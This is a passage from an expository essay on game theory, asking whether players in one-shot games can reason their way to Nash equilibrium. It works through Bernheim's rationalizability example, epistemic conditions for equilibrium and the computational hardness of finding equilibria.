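# Can players reason their way to equilibrium? Theory and evidence from one-shot games

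## Equilibrium and two ways to reach it

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what other people choose, as in price wars, wage talks, elections and card games. Its most widely used idea is the Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash worked out as a graduate student at Princeton in 1949. In an equilibrium, each player's choice is the best available given the choices of the others, so nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. How people would reach an equilibrium is a separate question, and a hard one when they have never met and will play only once.

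### A game and its equilibrium

A game consists of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, and it can't be compared with another player's payoff. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen point out in *Philosophy of Game Theory* that payoffs should already include anything that could sway a player's choice, such as concern for the other player. This matters a good deal when interpreting experiments.

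The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, made it up in 1950 for a seminar for psychologists at Stanford (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, 1994). Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
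|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Row expects Column to cooperate. Cooperating gives her 2 and defecting gives her 3, so defecting is her best reply, the strategy with the highest expected payoff given what she expects him to do. If she expects him to defect, cooperating gives her 0 and defecting gives her 1, so defecting is still her best reply. If she is unsure and thinks he will cooperate with probability p, her expected payoff is 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. Cooperating is therefore a strictly dominated strategy, meaning it does worse than some other strategy no matter what the opponent does. The same holds for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, though each would get 2 if both cooperated.

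Suppose Column gets 4 instead of 2 when both cooperate, with every other payoff unchanged. He no longer has a dominated strategy, since cooperating is better against a cooperator (4 against 3) and defecting is better against a defector (1 against 0). Row still defects. If Column works this out, he can delete the top row of the table, where she cooperates. Cooperating is then worse for him than defecting, so he deletes that too. Game theorists call this procedure iterated deletion. It removes strictly dominated strategies, then any that have become dominated as a result, and repeats until none are left.

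The second deletion requires more knowledge than the first. Row needs to know only her own payoffs. Column needs to know Row's payoffs, that she knows them, and that she is rational, meaning that she plays a best reply to whatever she expects. In a larger game with a third round, Row would have to know that Column knows all this, and each further round adds another layer. Till Grüne-Yanoff, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, warns that in a long chain even a small doubt about what the other player knows can make the argument fail.

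Many games have no dominated strategies. For these, theorists use the Nash equilibrium, a profile of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others. One can find it by checking each cell of the payoff table for a player who would gain by switching strategies alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, either player who switches alone from the cell where both defect drops from 1 to 0. At least one player gains by switching from every other cell, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

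Some games have no such cell. In matching pennies, two people each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. The game has an equilibrium only in mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over a player's strategies. If each player shows heads with probability one half, neither can do better than break even on average. Nash proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed.

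The meaning of a mixed strategy is less clear than its mathematics. The most obvious interpretation is that players deliberately toss coins. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen ask why anyone would bother, particularly if tossing takes time or attention, since in a mixed equilibrium a player does equally well with heads, tails or the toss. A second interpretation treats the probabilities as shares of a population, half of whom always show heads. A third, which goes back to John Harsanyi, treats them as the opponent's uncertainty. Row simply shows heads, and the one half is the probability Column assigns to her doing so. On this interpretation, an equilibrium describes what players expect of each other, so we need to explain how they come to expect it.

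### What players know about each other

Mutual knowledge is easy to confuse with common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows it. The fact is mutual knowledge because everyone knows it. Then one student says aloud that the instructor told him he would be late again. Now everyone knows that everyone knows, everyone knows that too, and so on without end, which makes the fact common knowledge. The students already knew the instructor would be late, so the announcement changes only what they know about one another.

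Game theorists usually assume that the game and the rationality of its players are both common knowledge. No real person holds infinitely many beliefs about other people's beliefs, but the assumption is convenient because it removes any limit on how many rounds of deletion players can carry out. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't need this assumption, since a player who ignored her opponent would still defect. That makes it useful for learning the vocabulary, but a poor guide to games where players must reason about each other.

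Mailath's (1998) survey for economists, *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, identifies two assumptions behind equilibrium. Maximisation means that players choose well given their expectations, and consistency means that those expectations are correct. He calls both assumptions heroic. Suppose hard work in a team is worthwhile only if everybody works hard. Bruce works hard because he thinks the others will, while Sheila takes it easy because she thinks the others will. Both are maximising, but both have incorrect expectations. Rationality alone doesn't rule this out, so something else has to make people's expectations consistent.

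### Nash's two readings

Nash made two suggestions about what that might be. Both appear in the closing pages of his 27-page doctoral thesis of 1950. According to Harold Kuhn, a fellow student, Nash published them nowhere else.

In one interpretation, the players are rational, know the full structure of the game and play it once. Nash asked what a "rational" prediction of their behaviour would look like. He thought it should be unique, that the players should be able to deduce it and use it, and that knowing it should not lead any of them to act against it. A prediction that meets these conditions must be an equilibrium. Nash called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation", but it became the standard one.

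Nash called the other the mass-action interpretation. It does not require participants to understand the game or be capable of complicated reasoning. Nash imagined a large population for each position in the game, such as Row and Column, with players drawn at random from each to play repeatedly. Each pure strategy (a definite choice, with no randomising) has a stable average frequency in its population. People gradually gather evidence about which strategies do best against the current frequencies. Once they know and use only those strategies, the frequencies form an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator against any mix of partners, so cooperation disappears without anyone reasoning about anyone else. Reinhard Selten, who shared the Nobel prize with Nash and Harsanyi, remarked that Nash's interpretation lay "buried in his unpublished dissertation"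 while biologists independently arrived at much the same idea.

In *Modeling Rational Players*, the economist Ken Binmore (1987) called an approach eductive if players reach equilibrium by reasoning and evolutive if they reach it by trial, error and adjustment, and the names stuck. By his count, one could easily list ten rival notions of equilibrium at the time, each with a serious claim to be the right one for games played in stages.

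### Where each route gives out

The evolutive route has the better reputation. Mailath examined four common justifications for equilibrium and found learning the least problematic. Talking beforehand works in some cases, since an agreement that everyone expects the others to keep has to be an equilibrium. But if Bruce gains from his colleagues' effort whatever he means to do himself, he will urge them all to work hard and promise to do the same, so his promise carries no information. People who prefer different equilibria may also never agree, and their negotiation is itself a game, so we would again have to explain why the players reach equilibrium. The third justification is that a theory of play known to all the players must predict an equilibrium, which presupposes that such a theory exists. The fourth is focal points, options that stand out so clearly that each player expects the others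 to pick them.

Learning can also fail to reach equilibrium, and Nash assumed away the largest problem in his sketch by starting from frequencies that were already stable. Theorists can show that in large populations, if adjustment settles down, it settles on an equilibrium, but it may not settle down. Suppose the people in one population win at matching pennies by matching and those in another win by differing. If most matchers show heads, their opponents learn to show tails, the matchers switch to tails, and the opponents go back to heads. Depending on how people adjust, these swings may die away or go on indefinitely. Lloyd Shapley published an early example of a process that never settles in 1964.

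A population can stop changing without being at equilibrium. Jörgen Weibull, one of the speakers Kuhn and colleagues brought together, showed that this can happen when people only copy strategies already in use. If everyone cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, there is no defection to copy, so cooperation continues forever even though it is not an equilibrium. This looks fragile, since a few accidental defectors would do well and spread. Weibull's positive result therefore applies only to processes that start with every strategy in use and, again, only if they converge.

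Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) argue in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* that when people play a new game, their experience with similar games can justify an equilibrium prediction. If they lack that experience, only their reasoning about the game can justify it.

Mailath wrote that there is "no compelling introspective argument for any useful equilibrium notion", meaning no convincing case that players would reach equilibrium by reasoning alone. In his view, the best attempts assume that every player knows what every other player expects, which is almost as strong as assuming equilibrium. Weaker notions avoid this assumption. The main one allows only rationalizable strategies, which a player can defend with beliefs consistent with everyone being rational, but it rules out very little in most games.

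One introspective argument starts from the idea that a player can work out what her opponent will do by imagining herself in his place. Jacobsen gave it a formal version in 1996, which Grüne-Yanoff sets out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The player chooses rationally in both imagined positions and assumes the opponent is like her, so she expects him to choose whatever she would in his place. Her own choice and her expectation about him then form an equilibrium. But in a game with several equilibria, the two players may each arrive at a different one. The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a deeper objection. The opponent is trying to predict her choice, so to simulate him she has to predict it too, and someone who can already predict her own choice has nothing left to deliberate about.

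Grüne-Yanoff also finds no general justification for equilibrium in one-shot play, but he makes an exception for games that can be solved by iterated deletion. The exception is sizeable, and it lets us check Mailath's claim by asking how far valid arguments lead toward equilibrium in particular games and how far people follow those arguments.

### How one-shot experiments work

Checking the second part requires a setting that prevents learning. Experimenters pay participants in cash according to their choices, so that mistakes cost them money. They match people anonymously, so that no one has a reputation to protect or a favour to return. They withhold the results of each game until the session is over.

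The last precaution separates the eductive route from the evolutive one. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, note that experimenters more often have a large pool of people play the same game many times, with a new partner each time. This prevents lasting relationships but still allows learning, and even unsophisticated learning may converge to equilibrium. So if players are at equilibrium in round twenty, we can't tell whether any of them reasoned their way there. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's own participants played 16 different games, with a new partner for each and no feedback. Where other researchers repeated a single game, Costa-Gomes and Crawford are willing to treat the first round as one-shot play if the group is large enough for each person to ignore their influence on later rounds.

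A player's payoff in an experiment may not be just the money she earns. Someone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma for money may care what the stranger earns. If so, the table on the screen does not describe the game she is playing, and her choice is no evidence of faulty reasoning. Weibull has argued on these grounds that most claims that equilibrium fails in the laboratory are premature, because the experimenters did not measure preferences separately. To separate unselfishness from a mistaken view of the opponent, experimenters need games in which the two would lead to visibly different choices.

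The other doubt, which Mailath credits to Andrew Postlewaite and Larry Samuelson, is that ordinary life contains no one-shot games. People come to the laboratory with rules of thumb formed in ongoing dealings, and these rules work badly there until people have had time to adjust. This is a good reason to be careful about applying laboratory results to markets or workplaces. It matters less for the eductive claim, since a player who could reason her way to equilibrium would not need time to adjust.

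## A game with one equilibrium that rationality does not force

Iterated deletion takes reasoning players to equilibrium in some games, but it needs a dominated strategy to start from. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984), the economist Douglas Bernheim gives an example whose core has no dominated strategy. The core has exactly one equilibrium, so the players don't have to choose between rival ones. Yet even if both know the payoffs, and know to any depth that the other is rational, they can't deduce that they will play the equilibrium.

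### The game

Row chooses Top, Middle or Bottom, and Column chooses Left, Centre or Right. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Row's best reply to Left is Bottom, to Centre is Middle, and to Right is Top. Column's best reply to Top is Left, to Middle is Centre, and to Bottom is Right. Only Middle and Centre are best replies to each other, so they form the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

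Mixed strategies add no other equilibria. Middle gives Row 5, 3 or 5, depending on Column's choice, while tossing a coin between Top and Bottom gives her 3.5, 2 or 3.5 on average. Middle is always better, so she would never mix Top with Bottom. If she mixed Top with Middle, Column would never choose Right, because Centre gives him more against either. Top is better for her than Middle only against Right, so she would then drop Top. The same argument rules out mixing Middle with Bottom. If Row does not mix, Column has a single best reply, so he does not mix either, and the table already covers that case.

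The payoffs add up to 7 in every cell except the middle one, where they add up to 6. In each of the four corners, one player gets all 7. Row gets it at Top-Right and Bottom-Left, and Column gets it in the other two, so the corners form a game of matching pennies.

### A belief for every choice

Suppose Row plays Top because she expects Column to play Right. She believes that he will play Right because he expects her to play Bottom, that he expects Bottom because he thinks she expects Left, and that he thinks she expects Left because he thinks she thinks he expects Top. The chain has now returned to Top, so she can extend it indefinitely by repeating the same four steps.

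Everyone in this story plays a best reply at every step, so Row never has to suppose that Column is irrational or that he thinks she is. She does have to suppose that he is wrong about what she expects, since she expects Right but thinks he thinks she expects Left. Rational players can have incorrect expectations. All four corner strategies are on the loop, so Column can justify Left or Right by the same reasoning, and Row can justify Bottom. Middle and Centre are best replies to each other, so they form a separate loop of two.

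Bernheim calls a strategy rationalizable if a player can defend it with an endless series of beliefs of this kind. He assumes that each player assigns probabilities to the opponent's choices and maximises expected payoff, and that this is common knowledge. Row's beliefs may then give positive probability only to choices that Column could defend with beliefs of his own, which may give positive probability only to choices Row could defend, and so on. Equivalently, the rationalizable strategies form the largest sets, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to some belief over the other player's set. In Bernheim's example, all three rows and all three columns are rationalizable.

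In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984), David Pearce independently arrived at the same concept. He asked what one can infer about a game's outcome from the players' rationality and information alone, and also concluded that the outcome need not be an equilibrium. According to *Rationalizability and correlated equilibria*, Tan and Werlang in 1984 and Bernheim in 1985 formally proved that rationalizability is equivalent to common knowledge of rationality.

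With two players, the rationalizable strategies are exactly those that survive iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies, because a strategy is strictly dominated, possibly by a mixed strategy, if and only if it is a best reply to no belief. The first round of deletion therefore removes the strategies that no belief could justify, and the next removes those a player could justify only by expecting the opponent to play one of the deleted strategies. Bernheim's full game, which has a fourth row and a fourth column omitted from the table above, takes two rounds. No belief would lead Column to play his fourth strategy, so it is deleted first. Row could justify her fourth strategy only by giving some probability to Column's fourth, so hers is deleted next. Deletion then stops at the nine cells in the table.

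With three or more players, the two procedures can give different results. Bernheim rules out the belief that two opponents' choices are correlated, because people who choose separately cannot affect each other. This leaves fewer beliefs that could justify a strategy, so fewer strategies may survive than under deletion.

Bernheim also connects rationalizability to the evolutive route. If Row and Column start at Top and Left, and each then switches to the best reply to the other's last choice, they move to Bottom and Left, then Bottom and Right, then Top and Right, and back to Top and Left. Bernheim proved that if the equilibrium strategies are the only rationalizable ones, this kind of adjustment leads to them from every starting point. So simple learners could go round forever in the same loop that prevents Row from reasoning her way to Middle.

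Rationalizability can be weak even where the sensible choice is obvious. Bernheim credits Mark Machina with a game in which two people each name a positive whole number. Whoever names the lower number wins 1 from the other, and neither wins anything if they tie. Naming 1 never does worse than naming any other number, and it is the only equilibrium. Yet a player can defend naming 50 by expecting 51, which the opponent could defend by expecting 52, and so on without end. Bernheim rules out every choice except 1 by requiring that players never treat any choice as completely impossible. This requirement does not rule out the corners of his own example. If Row thinks Column will not play Centre, Top is her best choice whenever she gives Right a probability of at least 5/7, so she can have considerable doubt about Right and still choose Top.

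### The case for the equilibrium

Someone who thinks rational players should choose Middle and Centre can argue from what the players expect of each other. Row and Column have no history and no information beyond the table, so if Row has a good reason to expect Right, Column can find it in the table too. He would then know that she expects Right and will play Top, and he would play Left. A reason that both can see therefore can't support an expectation of Right. The same is true of Left, Top and Bottom. Only an expectation of Middle and Centre gives neither player a reason to do something else once both know about it.

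The known-theory argument makes this precise. Suppose that a correct theory of rational play names one choice for each player, and that both players know the theory. Row then knows what Column will choose. Since she is rational, she plays a best reply to that choice, and since the theory is correct, her reply is the choice it names for her. The same is true of Column, so the two choices are best replies to each other and form an equilibrium.

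We can test this on all nine cells, and only Middle and Centre passes. If the theory predicted Top and Right, Column would expect Top and switch to Left, gaining 7. If it predicted Top and Left, Row would switch to Bottom. Column would switch from Bottom and Left to Right, and Row would switch from Bottom and Right to Top. The four cells between the corners fail as well. At Top and Centre, for instance, Row would rather play Middle and Column would rather play Left.

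The economist Leif Johansen published a version of the argument in 1982, which Hu and Kaneko reconstruct in *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games* (2026). Johansen assumed that players decide only on the basis of the available strategies and the payoffs, and that each takes the other to be rational in the same way. He also assumed that if a decision is rational for one player, the other can correctly predict it, and that each player maximises his or her payoff given the predicted decision. He claimed that in a game with a single equilibrium, these postulates lead both players to it. The argument relies mainly on the postulate about prediction. If Top were a rational decision for Row, Column could predict it and play Left, but Row could predict Left, and Top would not maximise her payoff against it. Hu and Kaneko observe that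 Johansen never defined "rational", and that he applied the word to players in one postulate and to decisions in another.

### Best against all predictions or against some

In their own case for equilibrium, Hu and Kaneko look for a set of possible decisions for each player. In their reading of Nash, a player's decision must be best against *all* of the predictions that the other player's set allows, whereas in rationalizability it need only be best against *at least one*.

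The "some" version of the test begins with every strategy in Bernheim's game allowed. For Row, Top is best against Right, Middle against Centre and Bottom against Left. Each of Column's strategies is also best against one of Row's, so all of them pass and the sets do not change.

Now suppose each player's decision must be best against all of the other's possible decisions, not just some of them. If Right is possible for Column, Row must choose Top, because only Top is best against Right. Column must then choose Left, because only Left is best against Top, which contradicts the assumption that Right was possible. Left leads to a similar contradiction, because Row must then choose Bottom, and Column must respond with Right. Column can therefore choose only Centre, and Row only Middle, which reduces the possible outcomes from nine to one.

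Hu and Kaneko prove that this holds generally. Two sets of decisions pass the "all" test exactly when pairing any decision from one with any decision from the other gives an equilibrium. If a game has only one equilibrium, the test picks it out. They don't let players randomize, so matching pennies has no solution in their framework. Games with several equilibria may also leave players unable to settle on one. Hu and Kaneko attribute these cases to the limits of what players can decide from payoffs and logic, not to a failure of the theory, and think players then need something else, such as social norms.

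They prefer "all" because, they argue, Row should treat Column as an independent decision-maker. If the theory leaves him several choices, she can't pick one for him and reply to that. Rationalizability lets her do so "without any reasoning", and lets her assume that he does the same about her, at every level of the chain. They conclude that it is a poor account of how a rational person makes predictions, although textbooks often present it as the faithful one.

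One of their examples makes this complaint easy to sympathise with. Each player has a safe strategy and two others. If both play safe, they get 5 each. If only one does, both lose 2. If neither does, they play matching pennies for stakes of 1. Every strategy is rationalizable here too, but a person who gave up the chance of 5 to play matching pennies with a stranger would need an odd belief about what the stranger would do.

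In Bernheim's game, by contrast, both players can do better away from equilibrium. He notes that if both keep to the corners and are equally good at outguessing each other, they average 3.5 each, against 3 in equilibrium, so both would be glad to rule out Middle and Centre. This suggests they might play corners, but it doesn't give either of them a reason to. A player who thought the opponent equally likely to choose either corner should choose the middle, which gives 5 against both. Against a corner player, Row and Column would each play a corner only if they thought they had at least a 5/7 chance of outguessing the other. They can't both be right about that, because one wins exactly when the other loses.

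### What the case assumes

The known-theory argument shows that if a theory specifies a single rational choice for each player, that choice is part of an equilibrium. It gives no reason to think such a theory exists. Mailath made this objection in general terms, and Bernheim's game illustrates it with a theory that allows several rational choices. Suppose that, under the correct theory, Top, Middle and Bottom are all rational for Row, and Left, Centre and Right are all rational for Column. Both players can know this theory without wanting to depart from it. Row knows that Column might do anything, so she may hold any belief about what he will do, and each of her three choices is best for some belief. This theory meets all of Nash's conditions for a rational prediction except uniqueness.

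Bernheim quotes an older remark by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa to the same effect. If we call a player irrational for departing from the equilibrium, we have to admit that the opponent might be irrational in this sense, in which case departing is rational.

The argument from shared reasons has a similar gap. It shows that Row can't have a good reason, visible to both players, for being confident of Right, but not that she has a good reason for being confident of Centre. An expectation of Centre would survive if both players shared it, but this counts in its favour only if they have to share an expectation. They might have different expectations, or no firm ones.

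If Row has no idea what Column will do, she can treat Column's three strategies as equally likely and choose Middle, which then has an expected payoff of 13/3 (about 4.3), compared with 3 each for Top and Bottom. Column would choose Centre for the same reason. So two players who gave no thought to each other's reasoning would play the equilibrium, and an experimenter could not tell from their choices whether they had reasoned their way there.

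Caution also leads to Middle, since it yields at least 3 while either corner could yield nothing. This is essentially the reasoning that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern recommended for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In those games your opponent gains by holding you down to what you can guarantee, so you may as well guarantee as much as possible. But a player who maximises expected payoff and is 90% sure of Right does better with Top than with Middle, even if the other 10% goes on Left (6.3 against 5). In many other games, the cautious choice is not an equilibrium strategy.

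Another common argument is that equilibrium is the only outcome after which neither player regrets their choice. This is true of Bernheim's game, but players choose before they know what the other has done. Bernheim answers that a choice is rational if consistent beliefs can justify it at the time, even if another choice looks better in hindsight. Even an agreement to play the equilibrium doesn't strictly compel anyone. A player might break it because she expects the other player to break it, believing that he expects the same of her. Bernheim thinks this unlikely, and it probably is, but strangers in a one-shot game haven't made an agreement.

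Hu and Kaneko require a player's choice to be best against all the choices she thinks her opponent might make. I find this requirement more plausible as a condition on theories than as advice to a player. People routinely make rational choices that don't meet it, as when they carry an umbrella on a day that may stay dry. If Row thinks both Left and Right possible, no choice is best against both, and she still has to choose. The requirement avoids this problem by ruling out beliefs that count both as possible. Players who already accept it will arrive at Middle and Centre, but players can be rational in Bernheim's sense without accepting it.

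### Choices that reasoning leaves undecided

Rationalizability sorts strategies into those a player can defend and those she can't. Cubitt and Sugden (2014), in *Common reasoning in games*, argue that it doesn't show how the players themselves would arrive at this sorting. They model the reasoning explicitly by giving the players premises and rules of inference that each accepts and expects the others to accept. The premises include a standard of rational choice. For any given strategy, the players may be able to prove that it is permissible, that it is impermissible, or neither.

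Their example is a road with three lanes, the middle one for overtaking in both directions. Two drivers approach each other, and each can stay in lane or pull out. Each gets 0 if both pull out and 1 otherwise. A rational driver maximises expected payoff, giving some probability to any action that reasoning has shown to be permissible and none to any it has ruled out. Staying in lane is never worse than pulling out, so both drivers can prove that it is permissible.

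Pulling out is as good as staying in only for a driver who is certain that the other will stay in. If both drivers could prove that pulling out is permissible, each would have to allow that the other might do it, and pulling out would then be a mistake. If both could prove that it is impermissible, each would be certain that the other will stay in, and pulling out would then be harmless and so permissible. The only consistent answers permit one driver to pull out and forbid the other from doing so, but the drivers' positions are identical, so they could not work out from the game alone which of them may pull out.

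A three-player game rules out even the lopsided verdicts. Tom, Dick and Harry are staying at an isolated hotel, and each can eat in the restaurant or in his room. Tom wants to avoid Dick, Dick wants to avoid Harry, and Harry wants to avoid Tom. If the restaurant is permissible for Tom, it is impermissible for Harry, which makes it permissible for Dick, which makes it impermissible for Tom. Assuming instead that it is impermissible for Tom leads, by the same steps, to the conclusion that it is permissible for him. Cubitt and Sugden prove that no further premises or rules can settle the matter as long as the whole system stays consistent.

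Their procedure establishes even less in Bernheim's game. The players start with no predictions. In each round, they prove a strategy permissible if it is best for every belief consistent with what they have established so far, and impermissible if it is best for none. Each of the six strategies is best for some beliefs and not for others, so the players prove nothing in the first round, not even that Middle is permissible. The procedure then stops, because they have nothing new to reason from.

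This helps to explain why formal models sometimes appear to derive equilibrium from rationality. Robert Aumann's standard approach describes a set of possible situations, and what each player does, knows and believes in each. Suppose a model of Bernheim's game uses the standard of rationality from the road example, and each player's beliefs are independent of his or her own choice. Row then gives positive probability to exactly those choices that are best for Column given his beliefs about her, and he does the same for her. Beliefs that fit together in this way form an equilibrium, and the game has only one, so the players always choose Middle and Centre in the model. Yet players who reason from the same standard can't reach that conclusion, because the fit between their beliefs is built into the model. Cubitt and Sugden found the same pattern in another game and called it the "Proving Too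 Much Paradox".

### Players who simulate each other

Row might try to skip all this by imagining exactly what Column will think. In the classic example, from Arthur Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes is fleeing to Dover by train with Professor Moriarty in pursuit. Holmes can get off early at Canterbury, and he should if Moriarty expects him to go to Dover. But Moriarty can work that out and stop there too, in which case Holmes should go on to Dover, which Moriarty can also work out. The corners of Bernheim's game have the same structure, with Row as Holmes.

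Binmore modelled the players as computing machines, each of which tries to choose rationally by simulating the others' reasoning. Row's machine runs a copy of Column's, which runs a copy of Row's, and so on without end. Each copy needs an answer from the copy inside it before it can produce its own, so no copy ever produces one. Binmore concluded that "perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal". Cubitt and Sugden, who summarise his argument, add that Michael Bacharach raised a related doubt in the same year about whether players' own reasoning can always justify equilibrium play, even when a game has only one equilibrium.

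A machine could end the regress by stopping at a certain depth and inserting a guess there. In Bernheim's game, its choice would then depend on the guess and, unless the guess is Middle or Centre, on the depth. If the innermost guess is that Row plays Top, Column's reply is Left, and Row's reply to Left is Bottom. Column's reply to Bottom is Right, Row's reply to Right is Top, and the cycle repeats. The players in Cubitt and Sugden's model avoid the regress because they reason from a shared list of premises without simulating anyone. Cubitt and Sugden prove that this procedure always finishes, but it can finish without reaching a conclusion, as it does in this game.

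### Finding the equilibrium

Players who did accept equilibrium as the answer would still have to calculate it. This takes a few minutes in a table with nine cells, but it may be impractical in larger games, even though Nash proved that an equilibrium always exists.

Computer scientists place the problem of finding an equilibrium in a class called PPAD, where a solution always exists but may be hard to find. The standard example is a network of one-way paths in which every point has at most one way in and one way out. You start at a point with no way in. The path from there must end somewhere, but the network may have exponentially more points than the rules describing it have symbols, and nobody knows a method that is always much faster than a long search. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that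 finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even if players tolerate a small possible gain from switching, provided that the tolerance shrinks suitably as games get larger. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class.

A fixed tolerance makes the task easier, but it may still be hard. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) showed that for some fixed tolerance, a game with n strategies per player takes roughly n to the power log n steps, which essentially matches the best known method. With a thousand strategies per player and logarithms to base 2, that is around 10 to the power 30 steps.

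Rubinstein's result depends on an unproven assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, which says that the path problem takes nearly exponential time. The original Exponential Time Hypothesis is a different claim, about a logic problem called 3SAT, and algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new algorithms still take time whose exponent grows only slightly more slowly than the number of variables. Deng and colleagues point out that the PPAD version already allows for savings of that size, so the refutation doesn't directly contradict it. Rubinstein's bound therefore still holds if the PPAD version is true. PPAD-completeness doesn't depend on either hypothesis.

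Under the same assumption, Deng and colleagues show that even very loose approximations are hard to find. With payoffs between 0 and 1, no player can gain more than 1 by switching strategies, so any set of strategies is an approximate equilibrium if the tolerance is 1. For every fixed tolerance below 1, there is a number of players at which finding an approximate equilibrium takes more than polynomial time. This holds even if a fixed share of the players, short of all of them, may gain more than the tolerance by switching.

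These results concern the hardest games of a given size, so they don't affect whether someone can solve a small game in a laboratory. They do matter for Nash's rationalistic reading, which requires that players be able to deduce the prediction. They also limit the evolutive route, since a learning process that quickly reached equilibrium in every game would be a fast way of computing one. Iterated deletion takes much less computation. A computer can check whether a strategy is dominated by solving a standard optimisation problem, and there are never more rounds than strategies to delete. In large two-player games, players could therefore feasibly work out which choices are rationalizable, even though finding an equilibrium among them might be beyond anyone's ability.

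## What players must know about each other's beliefs

Row can justify playing a corner in Bernheim's game only by supposing that Column is wrong about what she expects. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) proved in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that two players are at equilibrium if each knows what the other expects, they know each other's payoffs, and they know that both are rational. Aumann and Brandenburger were looking for epistemic conditions, meaning conditions on what players know and believe, that guarantee equilibrium while assuming as little as possible.

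### Knowing the other's choice

If every player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then the players' choices form an equilibrium, because each player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices. No player has to know the others' payoffs, that the others are rational, or that they know her choice.

In one of their examples, Rowena and Colin each choose C or D. They get 2 each if both choose C, 1 each if both choose D, and nothing if they differ. Each is certain that the other will choose D, so both choose D, which is an equilibrium. But Rowena doesn't know that Colin is certain. She thinks there is an even chance that he considers her equally likely to choose C or D and will choose D anyway. That would be irrational, since C would then give him 1 on average and D only 1/2. So the two are at equilibrium even though Rowena isn't sure that Colin is rational.

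Strangers who choose at the same moment can't know each other's choices. At best, they might know each other's expectations.

### Two players who know each other's conjectures

A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities she gives to the other players' choices. Aumann and Brandenburger assume that each player makes a definite choice, so a player's mixed strategy describes the other players' uncertainty about what she will choose, as in Harsanyi's interpretation. They count a player as knowing something if she gives it probability 1.

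Their Theorem A covers two-player games. If both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know both conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Colin's conjecture is a probability distribution over Rowena's strategies, so it has the form of a mixed strategy for her. Her conjecture likewise has the form of a mixed strategy for him. Under these conditions, the two mixed strategies are best replies to each other.

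Colin is certain of Rowena's payoffs, of her conjecture about his choice, and that she will play a best reply to that conjecture. Any choice he thinks she might make must therefore be a best reply to her conjecture. The same holds for any choice she thinks he might make. Each conjecture thus gives positive probability only to best replies to the other, so the two conjectures, treated as mixed strategies, form an equilibrium.

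In Bernheim's game, this leaves only Middle and Centre, since no expectation of a corner survives once both players know about it.

Under the theorem, the players' conjectures form an equilibrium, but their choices may not. In matching pennies, Rowena and Colin may each think the other is equally likely to show heads or tails, and both may know this, but no pair of sides they can show is an equilibrium.

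Theorem A does not require common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger list more than a dozen works, including two of their own, that had linked equilibrium to common knowledge of the game or of the players' strategies. An earlier version of the theorem, by Tan and Werlang in 1988, assumed common knowledge of the payoffs, the conjectures and the players' rationality. Theorem A requires only that each player know these things, not that each know the other knows them. In Bernheim's table, common knowledge of rationality allows all nine cells, but only one remains if each player knows the other's payoffs, rationality and conjecture.

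### Three or more players

If a third player, Matt, joins the game, Rowena and Colin may have different conjectures about him, and then no single mixed strategy can represent both. Each player's conjecture also now covers combinations of the other two players' choices. Matt might think that Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to show heads or tails but will probably show the same side. In an equilibrium, however, players choose independently.

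Theorem B deals with both problems by making stronger assumptions. The payoffs and the players' rationality still need only be mutual knowledge, but the conjectures must be common knowledge. The players must also have a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because their information does. Then everyone has the same conjecture about each player, and these shared conjectures form an equilibrium.

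Restricting the common prior to the cases where these conjectures are common knowledge gives one distribution over combinations of choices. All the players' conjectures come from this distribution, so no two players can disagree about a third. Rowena knows her own choice, but her conjecture about the others is the same whatever she chooses, so her choice is independent of theirs. This is true of every player, so the distribution is the product of separate mixed strategies, one for each player. By the argument from Theorem A, these strategies are best replies to one another.

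Aumann and Brandenburger use a three-player game to show that mutual knowledge of the conjectures would not be enough. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies, and Rowena wins if the sides match. Matt chooses West or East, which affects only his own payoff. West gives him 3 if the sides match and 0 if they differ, while East always gives him 2. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails with equal probability, so West gives Matt 1.5 on average and he chooses East.

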